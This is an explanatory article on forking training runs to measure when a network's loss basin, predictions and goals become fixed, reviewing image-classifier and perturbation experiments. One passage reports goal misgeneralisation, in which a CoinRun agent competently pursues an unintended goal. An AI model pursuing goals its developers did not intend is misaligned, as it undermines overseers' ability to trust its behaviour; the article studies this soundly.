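# Forking Training Runs to Find When a Neural Network's Solution Becomes Fixed

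## What it means to fork a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. This process is partly random because the examples are normally shuffled. To fork a training run, researchers stop it partway, copy the network, and continue training both copies on the same data in different orders. They can then check whether the copies reach the same solution.

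To fork a training run is to start two or more continuations from the same saved state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a forked-run experiment as one that varies a single factor between these continuations and compares the resulting models. Forking at several points in training can show when an outcome becomes fixed. If copies made 10% of the way through training reach different solutions, and copies made at 30% reach the same one, then the solution stopped depending on chance somewhere between 10% and 30%. These comparisons require a criterion for whether two networks have reached the same solution, and there is more than one such criterion.

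### Gradient descent and its noise

An image classifier is a network that receives a picture and outputs a label. Its loss measures how badly its outputs match the correct labels on a set of examples. For a given set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights, and training is a search for weights that make it low.

The standard search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer draws a small random batch of examples, works out the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, write the step as

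$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \hat{R}_{\bar S}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $\bar S$ is the batch, $\hat R_{\bar S}$ is the loss on that batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and an image classifier usually trains for many epochs.

A batch is a sample, so its gradient points in a slightly different direction from the gradient of the full training set. Two runs with the same starting weights and different shuffles therefore take different first steps, compute their second gradients at different weights, and drift apart. Many training recipes also flip or crop the pictures at random, which is called augmentation. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat the random order and the random augmentation together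 as SGD noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also list an unintended source of variation, hardware that does not always return exactly the same result for the same calculation. The random initial weights do not contribute to the differences between copies in a fork, because all the copies share them.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. The weights are enough to use the network, but often not enough to continue its training exactly. Many optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into steps) keep running averages of past gradients, and a copy that starts without those averages will take different steps from the original for a while. When Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, continued a language model for one step from its checkpoints, they also loaded the optimizer's saved state. In *Self-Confirming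 Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator, the forks inherit the states of the model, the optimizer, the simulator and the random-number generators. Copies that inherit the generators' states and differ in nothing else will get the same shuffles and follow the same path, apart from hardware effects, so anyone who wants to study SGD noise has to give each copy a new random seed.

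### Why there is more than one solution

An enormous number of weight settings fit the training data well. If only one did, forking a run would reveal little. There are so many partly for the trivial reason that some changes to a network's weights don't affect its outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes. For example, two neurons in the same hidden layer can trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network still computes the same function. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ such orderings. With some common types of neuron, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights and halving all of its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

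The less trivial reason is that the data do not determine the function. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, (3, 7) and (10, 0) both solve $x + y = 10$. The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The networks scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests that departed from the training conditions.

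The differences can be large even on ordinary test images. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale of the random initial weights. In one set of runs, the networks all passed 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. They had chosen a very low learning rate to bring the effect out. Under a well-tuned recipe, the gap vanished and accuracy was 94.2%. We should expect the results of forks to depend on the recipe too, so a result for one way of training may not carry over to another.

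We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for every weight, and training as a noisy walk downhill. Fort and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe the low ground as many high-dimensional basins that meet in places. The walk ends in one basin, and the question is when it could no longer have ended in another.

### The procedure

Frankle and colleagues introduced the experiment in its present form, under the name "instability analysis". In general terms it goes as follows.

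1. Choose initial weights and train the network for $k$ steps. This network is the parent, and step $k$ is the fork point.
2. Save a checkpoint and make two or more copies of it. The copies are the parent's children, and siblings of one another.
3. Train every child to the end on the same data, with its own SGD noise. Keep the rest of the recipe the same for all of them.
4. Compare the finished siblings.
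5. Repeat for other values of $k$, and plot the difference between siblings against the fork point.

Siblings forked at $k = 0$ share only their initial weights and the recipe. Siblings forked at the final step are identical, because no training is left to separate them. The difference between siblings must therefore disappear at some fork point, and the experiment can only locate that point. A single pair might agree by luck. Frankle and colleagues averaged nine comparisons for each fork point, from three initializations with three runs each.

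*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses a slightly different setup, in which several networks share a data order until a "splitting epoch" and have independent orders from then on. This is equivalent to forking a single run, because networks with identical weights and identical noise stay identical until the split.

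Forking a run at ten evenly spaced points, starting from step 0, with two children at each point, takes about as much computing as twelve complete training runs. This is practical for a small image classifier but a serious obstacle for a large language model.

Experimenters can also vary factors other than noise. Barez and colleagues count an older experiment as the same design. In that experiment, poor-quality data early in training left permanent deficits, but the same data later in training did not.

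### The loss barrier

The weights of two finished siblings almost never match exactly, and the distance between them is hard to interpret. Two networks whose neurons have merely traded places can be far apart and still compute the same function. Frankle and colleagues instead look at what lies between the siblings. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two lists of weights, then any weighted average $\alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha) w_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is also a list of weights, and so also a network that one can test. These averages form the straight line from one sibling to the other. Write $E(w)$ for the error of the network with weights $w$. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends:

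$$B(w_1, w_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha) w_2\big) - \frac{E(w_1) + E(w_2)}{2}$$

Suppose one sibling misclassifies 8% of the test images, the other misclassifies 9%, and the worst network on the line between them misclassifies 40%. The siblings' mean error is 8.5%, so the barrier is 31.5 percentage points. If the worst error on the line were 9%, the barrier would be only half a point. Frankle and colleagues test 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and treat any barrier below two points as zero, to allow for measurement noise.

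Papers differ on the formula. Kwok and colleagues use the loss on the training data instead of the error. They also subtract the matching weighted average of the two ends at each point on the line, while Frankle and colleagues always subtract the plain mean. This second difference hardly matters when the siblings are nearly equal in quality, but it does when one is much worse. If the error climbs evenly from 8% at one end to 20% at the other, there is no hump, but the formula above still gives 6 points (20 minus 14). Subtracting the weighted average gives zero.

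Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is about zero. ("Mode" here means a solution that training finds.) "Linearly" means that the path between them is straight, which is a much stricter requirement than allowing it to curve. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different initial weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all the networks they examined, so a curved path does little to distinguish one pair of networks from another.

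A basin is a low-loss region of weight space in which all points are linearly connected. Fort and colleagues use the barrier between two siblings to define whether they are in the same basin. A zero barrier between two points does not prove that the whole region around them is free of barriers, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they make an extra assumption when they infer a shared basin from a zero barrier. A checkpoint is stable to SGD noise if its children end linearly connected whatever noise they receive. Frankle and colleagues found that standard image classifiers become stable in this sense early in training.

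### Basin, generalization strategy and goal

A fork can test which basin the weights are in. It can also test what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, which someone who plans to use the network is more likely to care about.

A network's generalization strategy is the rule that it in effect applies to inputs unlike its training data. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a language model receives three solved subtraction and addition problems, whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then the problem 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the count and 8 if it does the arithmetic. Both rules fit the solved problems, so only the model's answer to the last problem shows which rule it applies.

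For networks that act, "goal" means the outcome that an agent competently pursues. The best-known illustration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies on its way to a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as competent behaviour toward an unintended goal on inputs from outside the training distribution. Training performance may not reveal the problem beforehand, because two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and still differ elsewhere, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting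 Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. A goal could be considered a kind of generalisation strategy, but it deserves its own name because how an agent recognises coins and walls might be settled long before which of them it heads for.

*Model Merging* (2026) describes forking from intermediate checkpoints as a way to see when training "commits" to a linearly connected minimum. More broadly, commitment is the point in training after which a given property of the final network no longer depends on chance. This point may differ for the network's basin, strategy and goal.

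A run's basin could become fixed before its strategy or goal does. Fort and colleagues found that siblings in the same basin still disagree on some test images, though less than siblings in different basins do. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that two networks work by the same mechanism. The strategy could also become fixed before the basin. If the data and the training recipe allow only one workable rule, siblings will all learn it even when they fork at step 0 and end in different basins. Some of those basins may hold essentially the same network with its neurons in a different order.

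A property can keep changing after it is no longer open. Accuracy, for example, can rise for a long time after a fork by the same amount in every child. Wen and colleagues found that language models switch back and forth between strategies like the two above until late in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text), while the loss looks stable. They suspect that the data in each stretch of training push the model toward one strategy or the other. If so, the order of the data matters and the strategy is open until late. But they followed checkpoints of existing runs without forking them, and in principle every sibling might switch at the same moment.

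Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details of its training. A noise fork measures one part of this, the sensitivity to chance after step $k$. If siblings behave alike even when they fork at step 0, chance in the data order never affected that behaviour. If they differ after early forks but agree after later ones, chance affected the behaviour only up to some point in training.

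When outcomes become fixed matters in practice to people who want to know which goals training selects. If it happens early, early checks are more informative about the finished model, and an intervention has to come early to have much effect. The timing of interventions does seem to matter, though earlier is not always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added safety-related text to a language model's training data, starting either at the beginning of pretraining or 20% or 60% of the way through. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often gave the safest models, although they also meant less safety text in total.

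## Forks with different data order in image classifiers

Most of the evidence that a network's basin becomes fixed early comes from image classifiers, and later work followed the approach of two papers from 2020. Frankle and colleagues measured when each of five standard networks became stable to SGD noise. Fort and colleagues ran the same kind of fork on one of those networks and a few others, and measured several quantities besides the barrier. These results are old and the networks are small. The smallest has 266,000 weights, and even the largest is far smaller than a current language model.

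### When each network became stable

Frankle and colleagues define a checkpoint's instability as the difference between two finished siblings forked from it. Any measure of difference could work, but they mainly use the error barrier, with the two-point threshold for stability described earlier.

The five networks were trained on three sets of images. LeNet is a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All except LeNet are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

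When training forked at step 0, only LeNet was stable. The error along the line between its children's weights rose by less than one percentage point. For the other four networks, it rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% error on CIFAR-10. Averaging the weights of two ResNet-20 children could therefore produce a network no better than chance, even though both started from identical weights and each got more than 90% of test images right.

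As the fork point moved later, the barrier shrank until every network was stable:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
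| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

For the CIFAR-10 networks, these points fall within roughly the first three to five epochs. The ImageNet networks spent a sixth to a fifth of their training in the unstable phase, so "early" describes them less well.

The dates in the table are based on test error. Training error gives the same dates for LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but not for the ImageNet networks. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point tested. Kwok and colleagues mention a likely reason for such differences. A trained network does better on its training images than on new ones, so the error has more room to rise between two siblings. When a network between them mislabels a difficult image, the mistake adds to the barrier if both siblings label that image correctly, which is more likely for a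 training image, but not if both also get it wrong.

The date also depends on which images one uses to compute the barrier. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) split the training set by a score of how far off a network's predictions are early in training, and computed the barrier separately for easy and hard images. As the fork moved later, the barrier quickly fell close to zero on the easy images but remained high for longer on the hard ones. A barrier for the whole data set averages over these groups, so a network can pass the two-point threshold while how it will handle a difficult minority of images still depends on chance.

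### Checking that the early date is meaningful

When the fork point moves later, the children start from a more trained network and also have fewer steps left to drift apart. The barrier might therefore shrink just because late forks have less time to diverge.

Frankle and colleagues tested this objection by copying the network at step $k$, restarting the learning rate schedule, and training each child for as many steps as a complete run instead of only the steps that remained. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the curve of barrier against fork point was indistinguishable from the original one. Two ResNet-20 children that separated at step 2,000 and then trained for another 63,000 steps on different noise still ended in the same basin, while children that trained separately for the same number of steps from step 0 did not. The state of the network at the fork must therefore make the difference. The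 control covered only the CIFAR-10 networks, but the objection is weak for the ImageNet networks because their children still had at least 80% of training ahead of them when the barrier disappeared.

The error figures in the table are evidence against the idea that a network becomes stable only because it has almost finished learning. ResNet-20 still got a quarter of the test images wrong when it became stable, about three times its final error. Distances in weight space are further evidence for the CIFAR-10 networks, which were closer to their random initial weights than to their final weights when they became stable. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 had moved further and were already closer to their final weights.

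The siblings also do not converge to nearly the same weights. The final weights of two ResNet-20 siblings forked at step 2,000 were more than half as far apart as a network's initial and final weights. For ResNet-50, the figure was about a quarter. Every network on the lines between siblings had full or nearly full test accuracy. So a wide region becomes fixed, and noise still affects where in that region a child ends up.

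To test whether siblings stayed in a common region throughout training or separated and then met again, the experimenters saved ResNet-20 and VGG-16 siblings at every epoch and measured the barrier between them at the same point in training. Siblings that were connected at the end had generally been connected all along. The one exception was among VGG-16 networks with most of their weights removed. When these were forked at step 1,000, a barrier appeared soon after the split and then gradually fell to zero, so a barrier partway through training is not always permanent.

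### Why stability matters for sparse networks

Frankle and colleagues developed the fork partly to explain a puzzle about pruning, which means permanently setting some of a network's weights to zero. Pruning can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy, if the network is then trained some more. But a network that is this sparse from the start usually learns less well than the full network.

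*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reported an exception. It used a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning, which Frankle and colleagues generalized as follows.

1. Train the full network to step $k$ and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end.
3. Delete the weights that are closest to zero, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Return the surviving weights to the values they had at step $k$. This is called rewinding.
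5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

The result is a subnetwork, which consists of the weights from step $k$ and a mask that records which of them to keep. The original version always used $k = 0$, so the remaining weights went back to their random initial values. On small tasks, some of these subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy when trained alone. The hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network already contains such a subnetwork, called a "winning ticket". But other researchers found that on larger networks, the procedure's subnetworks did no better than randomly chosen ones.

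Frankle and colleagues forked the subnetworks themselves. They included versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained with a lower learning rate or a long warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. The 2018 work had introduced these changes to make pruning succeed. The accuracies below are for very sparse subnetworks reset to step 0. The VGG-16 subnetworks, for example, kept 1.5% to 5.5% of their weights.

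| Network | Full network's accuracy | Subnetwork's accuracy | Subnetwork stable at step 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | yes |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | no |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | yes |
| ResNet-20, warm-up | 89.7% | 89.6% | yes |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | no |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 91.7% | 91.6% | yes |
| VGG-16, warm-up | 93.4% | 93.2% | yes |
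| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | no |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | no |

Every stable subnetwork in the table came within 0.2 points of the full network, and every unstable one fell at least 2.4 points short.

Rewinding to a later step fixed the failures. ResNet-20's subnetworks became stable when rewound to step 500 (0.8% of training), VGG-16's to step 1,000, ResNet-50's to epoch 5 and Inception-v3's to epoch 6. They began to reach full accuracy at about the same points. Success in these experiments depended on the stability of the subnetwork, although *Model Merging* describes stability of the full network as the condition. ResNet-50's subnetworks succeeded from around epoch 5, but the full network was not stable until epoch 18.

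A natural explanation for the match is that the mask comes from the end of one training run, but the subnetwork then has to train again with new noise. If that noise can send the subnetwork to a different basin, the mask may suit a solution that the new run will never reach. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) supports a similar explanation. In its account, the mask identifies for the rewound network which slice of weight space meets the connected low-error region that the larger network found. It also reports that successful pruning produces a chain of solutions, each sparser than the one before and linearly connected to it, although a barrier may separate the first and last.

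Stable subnetworks do not always reach full accuracy. Randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks had almost no barriers but still fell short. When fewer than 13.4% of ResNet-20's weights or 1.2% of VGG-16's remained, no rewinding point that the experimenters tried gave full accuracy, though the error still dropped once the subnetworks became stable. The pruning results do show that the barrier has practical importance, because whether noise can still change the basin helps to predict whether a sparse network will train well.

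### What else changes while the basin is open

Fort and colleagues found a similar point in training for ResNet-20. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the barrier fell close to zero when they forked the run two to five epochs into training. In their appendix, they give the range across all their networks as 1% to 10% of training. These included a wider ResNet, a simple six-layer convolutional network, and versions of ResNet-20 without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network.

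They wanted to know what else was happening in those first epochs, and looked at a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. It describes how learning from one example changes the network's output on another. Take a network with a single output score $f_w(x)$ for a picture $x$, and let $J_w(x)$ be the list of slopes that give the change in the score for a small change in each weight. If the weights move by a small amount $\Delta$, the new score is approximately

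$$f_{w+\Delta}(x) \approx f_w(x) + J_w(x)\,\Delta$$

Now suppose SGD takes a step on another picture, $x'$. The step is $\Delta = -\eta\, J_w(x')^{\top} g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score for $x'$. Putting this into the formula above, the score for $x$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\kappa(x,x')\,g, \qquad \text{where } \kappa(x,x') = J_w(x)\,J_w(x')^{\top}$$

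If the kernel $\kappa$ is large for two pictures of cats and near zero for a cat and a truck, then training on one cat picture also changes the network's output on the other cat but barely changes its output on the truck. With several classes, $\kappa$ becomes a small matrix for each pair of pictures, but the idea is the same.

If the kernel never changed, the network would train exactly like a linear model, one whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. The usual classification loss of a linear model is convex, or bowl-shaped, so no barrier can separate two low points into different basins. Theorists have proved that the kernel stays nearly constant in extremely wide networks with very small learning rates. In ordinary networks it changes, and Fort and colleagues measured how fast. They computed the kernel for many pairs of training images at two moments 0.4 epochs apart and compared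 the two sets of numbers, ignoring their overall scale.

The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs. It then slowed as the barrier fell, and its speed settled at a low but nonzero value once the barrier was gone. Many training recipes lower the learning rate partway through, which by itself would slow the kernel down, but the pattern was the same at a constant learning rate.

They also trained a network normally for a while, then froze its kernel by replacing the network with its linear approximation at that point and training only the approximation. Freezing after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of freezing at the start. But it took 30 to 90 epochs of normal training, out of 200, before the frozen version could match a fully trained network. So ResNet-20's basin is settled well before the network has learned all the features it needs.

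The comparison with a full network at a very low learning rate is more informative. When both versions started from a point in the first few epochs, the full network clearly outperformed its linear approximation. This advantage disappeared for later starting points, at about the same point in training as the barrier between siblings did. The result is consistent with training being highly nonlinear before the basin is fixed and much more like descent in a single bowl afterwards, at least when the steps are small. But this is a correlation over time, and these measurements cannot establish that the slowing of the kernel fixes the basin.

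### Siblings in one basin still disagree

The most important result of Fort and colleagues for the question of when behaviour becomes fixed concerns the siblings' predictions. They took the share of test images to which two siblings give different labels, and divided it by the share that one would expect if the siblings made their mistakes independently. With error rates $p$ and $p'$ and $K$ classes, the expected share is

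$$Z = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

The first term covers images that only one sibling gets wrong, the second those that only the other gets wrong, and the last those that both get wrong but label differently. A distance of 1 means the siblings' mistakes are unrelated, and a distance of 0 means they agree on every image. For example, if two siblings each misclassify 8% of images on a ten-class task, $Z$ is about 15.3%. If they disagree on 7.6% of the images, the distance is about 0.5.

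Siblings from very early forks ended in different basins and were far apart by this measure. Siblings from later forks ended in the same basin and were closer, but the distance between them was still above zero when the barrier reached zero, and it kept falling as the fork moved later. So the random data order still affected individual predictions after it had stopped affecting which basin a run ended in. The experimenters used a constant learning rate and trained for 200 epochs, by which time the distances had levelled off. Neither drops in the learning rate nor too little time to diverge can therefore explain why later forks gave smaller distances.

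It is less certain how gradual that decline is. The same paper describes another run at a constant learning rate, in which the distances between siblings fall at an early fork point and then stay level. Frankle and colleagues simply counted the test images on which siblings disagreed. In their full networks, they found roughly the same number at nearly every fork point, and no relationship between that number and the barrier. The division by $Z$ cannot explain the difference between these results by itself, because $Z$ hardly changes if the siblings' accuracy hardly changes. The difference may come from the training recipes or the range of fork points.

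In their sparse networks, by contrast, disagreement fell along with the barrier. ResNet-20 subnetworks that went back to step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Once the subnetworks were stable, they disagreed on about 350. Some of this drop is automatic, since more accurate networks have fewer mistakes to disagree about. But disagreement also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum that their error rates allowed.

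These results conflict on how closely disagreement follows the barrier, but in all of them, siblings in the same basin classify some images differently. The outcome can therefore seem fixed when judged by the barrier but still open when judged by predictions, so the basin and the function need to be measured separately.

The disagreements between siblings don't by themselves show that the networks generalize differently. They occur on ordinary test images, of the same kind as the training images, and two networks can follow the same general rule yet differ on a few hundred blurry or ambiguous pictures. Testing whether siblings have different generalization strategies would require a diagnostic set, meaning test examples on which the candidate strategies give different answers, and neither paper used one.

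### Replications and the effect of the recipe

Later researchers have reproduced the main result several times. Di Carlo and colleagues forked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a much deeper network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100. In both cases, the loss on the line between siblings fell rapidly as the fork moved later, and a low-loss line appeared well before training ended. But the curvature of the landscape still rose along the line at later forks. Kwok and colleagues replicated the data-order fork as a baseline for their experiments, which make small changes to the weights instead of changing the noise. They also found that siblings with no barrier between them still differ in their internal representations. They suggest this is because connected networks can perform differently on individual examples, which is consistent with the disagreements in siblings' predictions.

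When a network becomes stable depends on the model and how it is trained. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) forked networks at step 0 and varied one ingredient at a time. On MNIST, a linear classifier had essentially no barrier under any recipe, as the convexity of its loss implies. A network with one hidden layer also had almost none when trained with SGD, just 0.05 percentage points on test images. With a high learning rate and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the barrier was 2.86 points. Adding a warm-up reduced it to 0.23. The warm-up lasted for only the first 5% of training, so its effect on the final barrier is further evidence that the first steps matter most.

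Depth can greatly increase the optimizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network of eight layers with no nonlinearity between them, so it could compute only linear functions. At a medium learning rate, SGD produced a barrier of 0.06 points on test images, while Adam produced one of about 74 points with the same network and data.

Their other comparisons help explain why LeNet was the exception in the 2020 experiments. Barriers grew when they moved from MNIST to more complex images. Barriers also grew when the hidden layer reused the same filter across the image, as convolutional networks do, but not when each position had its own filter. LeNet is fully connected and its task is easy, so either fact could explain why it was stable from the start.

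Because of this dependence on the recipe, experimenters have to control the noise to isolate another cause of divergence. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) holds the noise fixed and changes the training data, so any barrier between the networks must come from the data.

Replications so far have mostly used the same kinds of network as the original result. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) note in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that the evidence on low-loss paths in general still comes largely from classifiers, mainly on small image datasets such as CIFAR. They found such paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures to captions. Those paths are curved and connect independently trained networks, so they don't show when a fork of either model would become stable.

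## Forks that differ by a tiny change to the weights

When two siblings train on different data orders, every step adds a new random difference between them. If they end in different basins, this fork can't show whether the noise was large or training amplifies even small differences. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can instead give both siblings the same batches, augmentation and hardware behaviour, and make one small change to the weights of one sibling at the fork point. Any gap between them at the end must have grown from that change.

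The experimenter also chooses the size of the weight change, and trying many sizes shows how large a change a checkpoint withstands. A data-order fork shows only whether the checkpoint withstands SGD noise at the batch size and learning rate used, because the size of that noise depends on both.

### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021) ran an early version of this experiment after finding that different sources of randomness made trained networks differ by almost the same amount. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, they trained ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source, varying only the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation, or the tiny rounding differences from the graphics hardware's software library. Two networks from the same group disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, and varying all the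 sources together gave 10.7%.

They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They held all the randomness fixed and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images. This solves the puzzle, because any source of noise that changes the weights at all will cause at least this much variation.

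In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. After 500 epochs the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the two networks differed in which images they classified correctly.

The effect of a one-bit change to the weights depends on the model and the task. In a linear classifier, it altered none of the final predictions, but a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. On ImageNet, a one-bit change caused as much disagreement as all the noise sources together (about 21%), and the same was true of a small language model (about 17%). On MNIST, it caused only about half as much disagreement as the combined noise sources (0.30% against 0.56%). The network that Frankle and colleagues found to be stable from step 0 was also trained on MNIST.

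Summers and Dinneen didn't measure barriers, so these results concern predictions, not basins. They also ran a data-order fork, in which groups of networks trained identically for some number of epochs before receiving different noise. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually as the noise began later. If ResNet-14 behaves like ResNet-20, its basin would have become fixed well before epoch 50.

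This spread is weak evidence that the networks differed in any general way, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that accuracy on a finite test set varies more between runs than accuracy on the whole population of images does. For a task with two classes, and under an assumption about how well calibrated the runs are as a group, equally good networks with an error rate $e$ still have accuracies on $n$ test images that vary with a standard deviation of

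$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{2n}}$$

For a 10% error rate on 10,000 images, the formula gives a spread of 0.22 percentage points. Summers and Dinneen measured between 0.21 and 0.26. The formula is only a rough guide because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but much of the spread could come from chance differences in how each run classifies ambiguous images.

### Pushes of a chosen size

Kwok and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic test that can start at any checkpoint and use a push of any size. They call it a spawn-and-perturb experiment. It follows the procedure of a data-order fork until the experimenter has copied the network at step $t$. A push then changes the weights of one copy from $\theta_t$ to

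$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon$$

and both copies train to the end with identical noise. The parent can start from random weights or from a network that has already trained on another task.

The vector $\varepsilon$ sets the direction of the push, and the number $\sigma$ sets its size. Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of direction. A batch push follows the gradient on one extra batch of examples, so it lies in a direction training is likely to explore anyway. A Gaussian push uses a random number for each weight, drawn from the distribution that supplied the initial weights, so it samples a much broader range of directions.

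Pushes are comparable only if they share a scale. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is the raw direction and $\theta_{0,i}$ is the random initial value of weight $i$, the scaled push is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\lVert\hat\varepsilon\rVert}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}[\theta_{0,i}]}$$

The square root is roughly the norm of the full weight vector at initialization, so a perturbation with $\sigma = 0.01$ has about 1% of that norm. If the perturbation affects only some of the weights, the formula covers only those. A perturbation of $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ to a single weight therefore changes it by about one ten-thousandth of its typical initial size.

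The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 2% of training and then fell steadily. As a check, Kwok and colleagues ran pairs without perturbing either copy and confirmed that the two were identical at the end.

### Stability is a matter of degree

At step 0, batch pushes of $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ produced large barriers, and changing a single weight by that proportion also produced one. Such a change is much smaller than the noise from ordinary hardware. Two runs with the same initial weights and data order could therefore end in different basins just because the hardware rounded some numbers differently. Reordering the neurons of one sibling to match the other's did not remove the barriers.

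The same small changes to the weights had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, or about 125 steps in. The weights themselves must have reached a less sensitive state by then. Neither a shortage of time nor smaller steps can explain the drop, because 99.5% of training was left and the learning rate was still rising.

Stability kept increasing after that. By the halfway point, only very large pushes, about 10% of the initialization scale, still caused a barrier. The cause of this later increase is less clear, because by then the learning rate was falling and less training remained. Frankle and colleagues restarted the schedule after each fork to rule out such effects, but their forks used different data orders instead of pushes.

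These results mean that a description of a network as "stable" needs to name the disturbance it is stable to. Earlier experiments found that ResNet-20 becomes stable to SGD noise about 3% of the way through training, so it should be stable to that noise by the halfway point, but a large enough deliberate change to its weights at that point can still move it to another basin.

The direction of the push also matters. At step 0, Gaussian and batch pushes both led to high barriers. Later in training, Gaussian pushes led to lower barriers than batch pushes of the same size. Kwok and colleagues conclude that results from forks with SGD noise may not apply to other kinds of disturbance.

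They also compared their method with a data-order fork, using a batch push as large as the expected effect of one step of SGD noise. The single push gave barriers no higher than those from the data-order fork. This is expected, because siblings with different data orders get a fresh push at every step. A checkpoint that withstands one push of that size may still be unstable to continuing noise, which could partly explain why sensitivity to a single push drops so much earlier than 3% of training.

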